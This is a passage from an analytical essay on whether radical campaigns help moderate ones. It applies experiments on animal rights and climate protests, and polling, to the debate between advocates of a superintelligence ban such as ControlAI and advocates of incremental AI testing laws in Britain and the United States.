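*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports the most relevant experiments, because they separate radical aims from radical tactics. Each participant first read one of four descriptions of a campaign group, which combined moderate or radical aims with moderate or radical tactics. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it.

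The first experiment, on animal rights, had 1,116 American participants. The first activist group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals. Its tactics were either peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocking traffic, pouring animal blood on streets and delivery trucks, and sometimes advocating violence.

The second experiment, with 1,656 participants, was about climate change. This time the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within a year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. The researchers had published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

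The table gives average support for the moderate group. The figures for aims are averages of the two relevant versions.

| Experiment | Other group's tactics moderate | Other group's tactics radical | Other group's aims moderate | Other group's aims radical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 | 5.11 | 5.15 |
| Climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |

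Radical tactics by one group raised support for the moderate group by a small but statistically significant amount. Participants found the moderate group less extreme by comparison and identified with it more. Radical aims made no significant difference to support in either experiment, though they made participants identify a little more with the moderate group in the animal rights experiment but not in the climate one.

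ControlAI, MIRI and FLI mostly combine a radical aim with conventional tactics, and that combination had no clear effect in the study. The study therefore gives little evidence that asking for a ban makes testing laws more or less popular. If anyone in the AI debate increases support for moderates, it is more likely to be protesters who block doors, and ControlAI might even be one of the moderates who benefit.

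In the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group itself was 2.53 when its aims were radical and 4.46 when they were moderate, a bigger drop than radical tactics caused. But few Americans want to end meat-eating, whereas many tell pollsters that they oppose building superintelligence, so advocates of a ban might not lose as much support.

Later work points in a similar direction. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people invented newspaper articles about protests over sustainable food at a British university (485 participants) and fracking in the United States (455). In the British experiment, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the American one, it lowered support for the radicals but did not raise support for the moderates. Surveys of 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway in November 2022 suggest that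 the effect also occurs outside experiments. As people became more aware of the blockade, they identified more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group.

Extreme protest can still harm a cause as a whole. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments on movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion. Participants identified less with a cause when its activists' actions seemed harmful or very disruptive. Simpson and colleagues checked for this but found no drop in support for the movement's wider goals.

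All these studies measure public opinion, but ControlAI is trying to influence legislators. Simpson and colleagues also warn that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which made them more likely to contrast the two. Outside a laboratory, opponents may convince people that moderates and radicals are the same group, and this could reduce the benefit or reverse it. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan did something like this when he called FLI's statement a "Stop AI" letter.

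Narrower laws have an advantage in polls that doesn't depend on radical flanks. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between pairs of policies for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). They preferred mandatory safety standards to an outright ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%, and to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The institute also found that support for banning local data centres fell by about a third, from 57% to 38%, when people could choose standards instead.

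If voters see a ban and a testing law side by side, most will probably choose the testing law. This suggests that incrementalists have less to fear from ControlAI than tlevin thinks, at least with the public. It also suggests that ControlAI could raise much of the alarm and then see a law pass that it considers inadequate. A ban on "more powerful" systems is broader than one on superintelligence, so the 21% may understate support for what ControlAI wants.

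Brendan Steinhauser's response to the American bill shows how the contrast could work, since he credited its sponsors but called for something more measured. But tlevin's small victories have a precedent in tobacco, an industry Miotti discussed in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence* (2026). Most governments added warnings, taxes and advertising limits over several decades and never banned cigarettes. ControlAI won't rely on the same approach, mainly because it doesn't expect to have decades.

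Wiblin recommends that some people improve policy now while others prepare stronger laws for after a shocking incident. This avoids having to choose between the two approaches, but the same politicians will hear from both groups and may wonder which request to take seriously.

### Why the British government's answer does not settle it

When the British government refused to support Sobel's bill, it said it was exploring more targeted action. Ban advocates could claim that their bill had pushed ministers towards a compromise, but the government's answer is also consistent with the reply incrementalists could make, that ministers had rejected the ban and preferred an incremental approach all along.

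Ministers also had their own reasons to consider narrower measures, such as Labour's election promise and, by November, a cyberattack on the government that Burnham said AI tools had "enabled" (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the government also rejected a narrower measure, a kill switch. If ministers had wanted to compromise with the campaign, a kill switch was the obvious measure to accept.

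A government can also show interest without passing a law. 10 Downing Street says that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards "for discussion" before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Companies could take part in that discussion without accepting any new legal duty. Even if a law followed, nobody could observe what the same government would have done without ControlAI.

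A government bill that required only testing and reporting would provide better evidence, because the 70 or so parliamentarians who asked Burnham for a ban would have to decide how to vote. If they supported the bill and kept asking for a ban, the two approaches would look compatible. If they accepted the bill as sufficient, ControlAI's mild early requests would have lost it support for the ban. If they helped to defeat the bill because it was too weak, incrementalists would have a real grievance.
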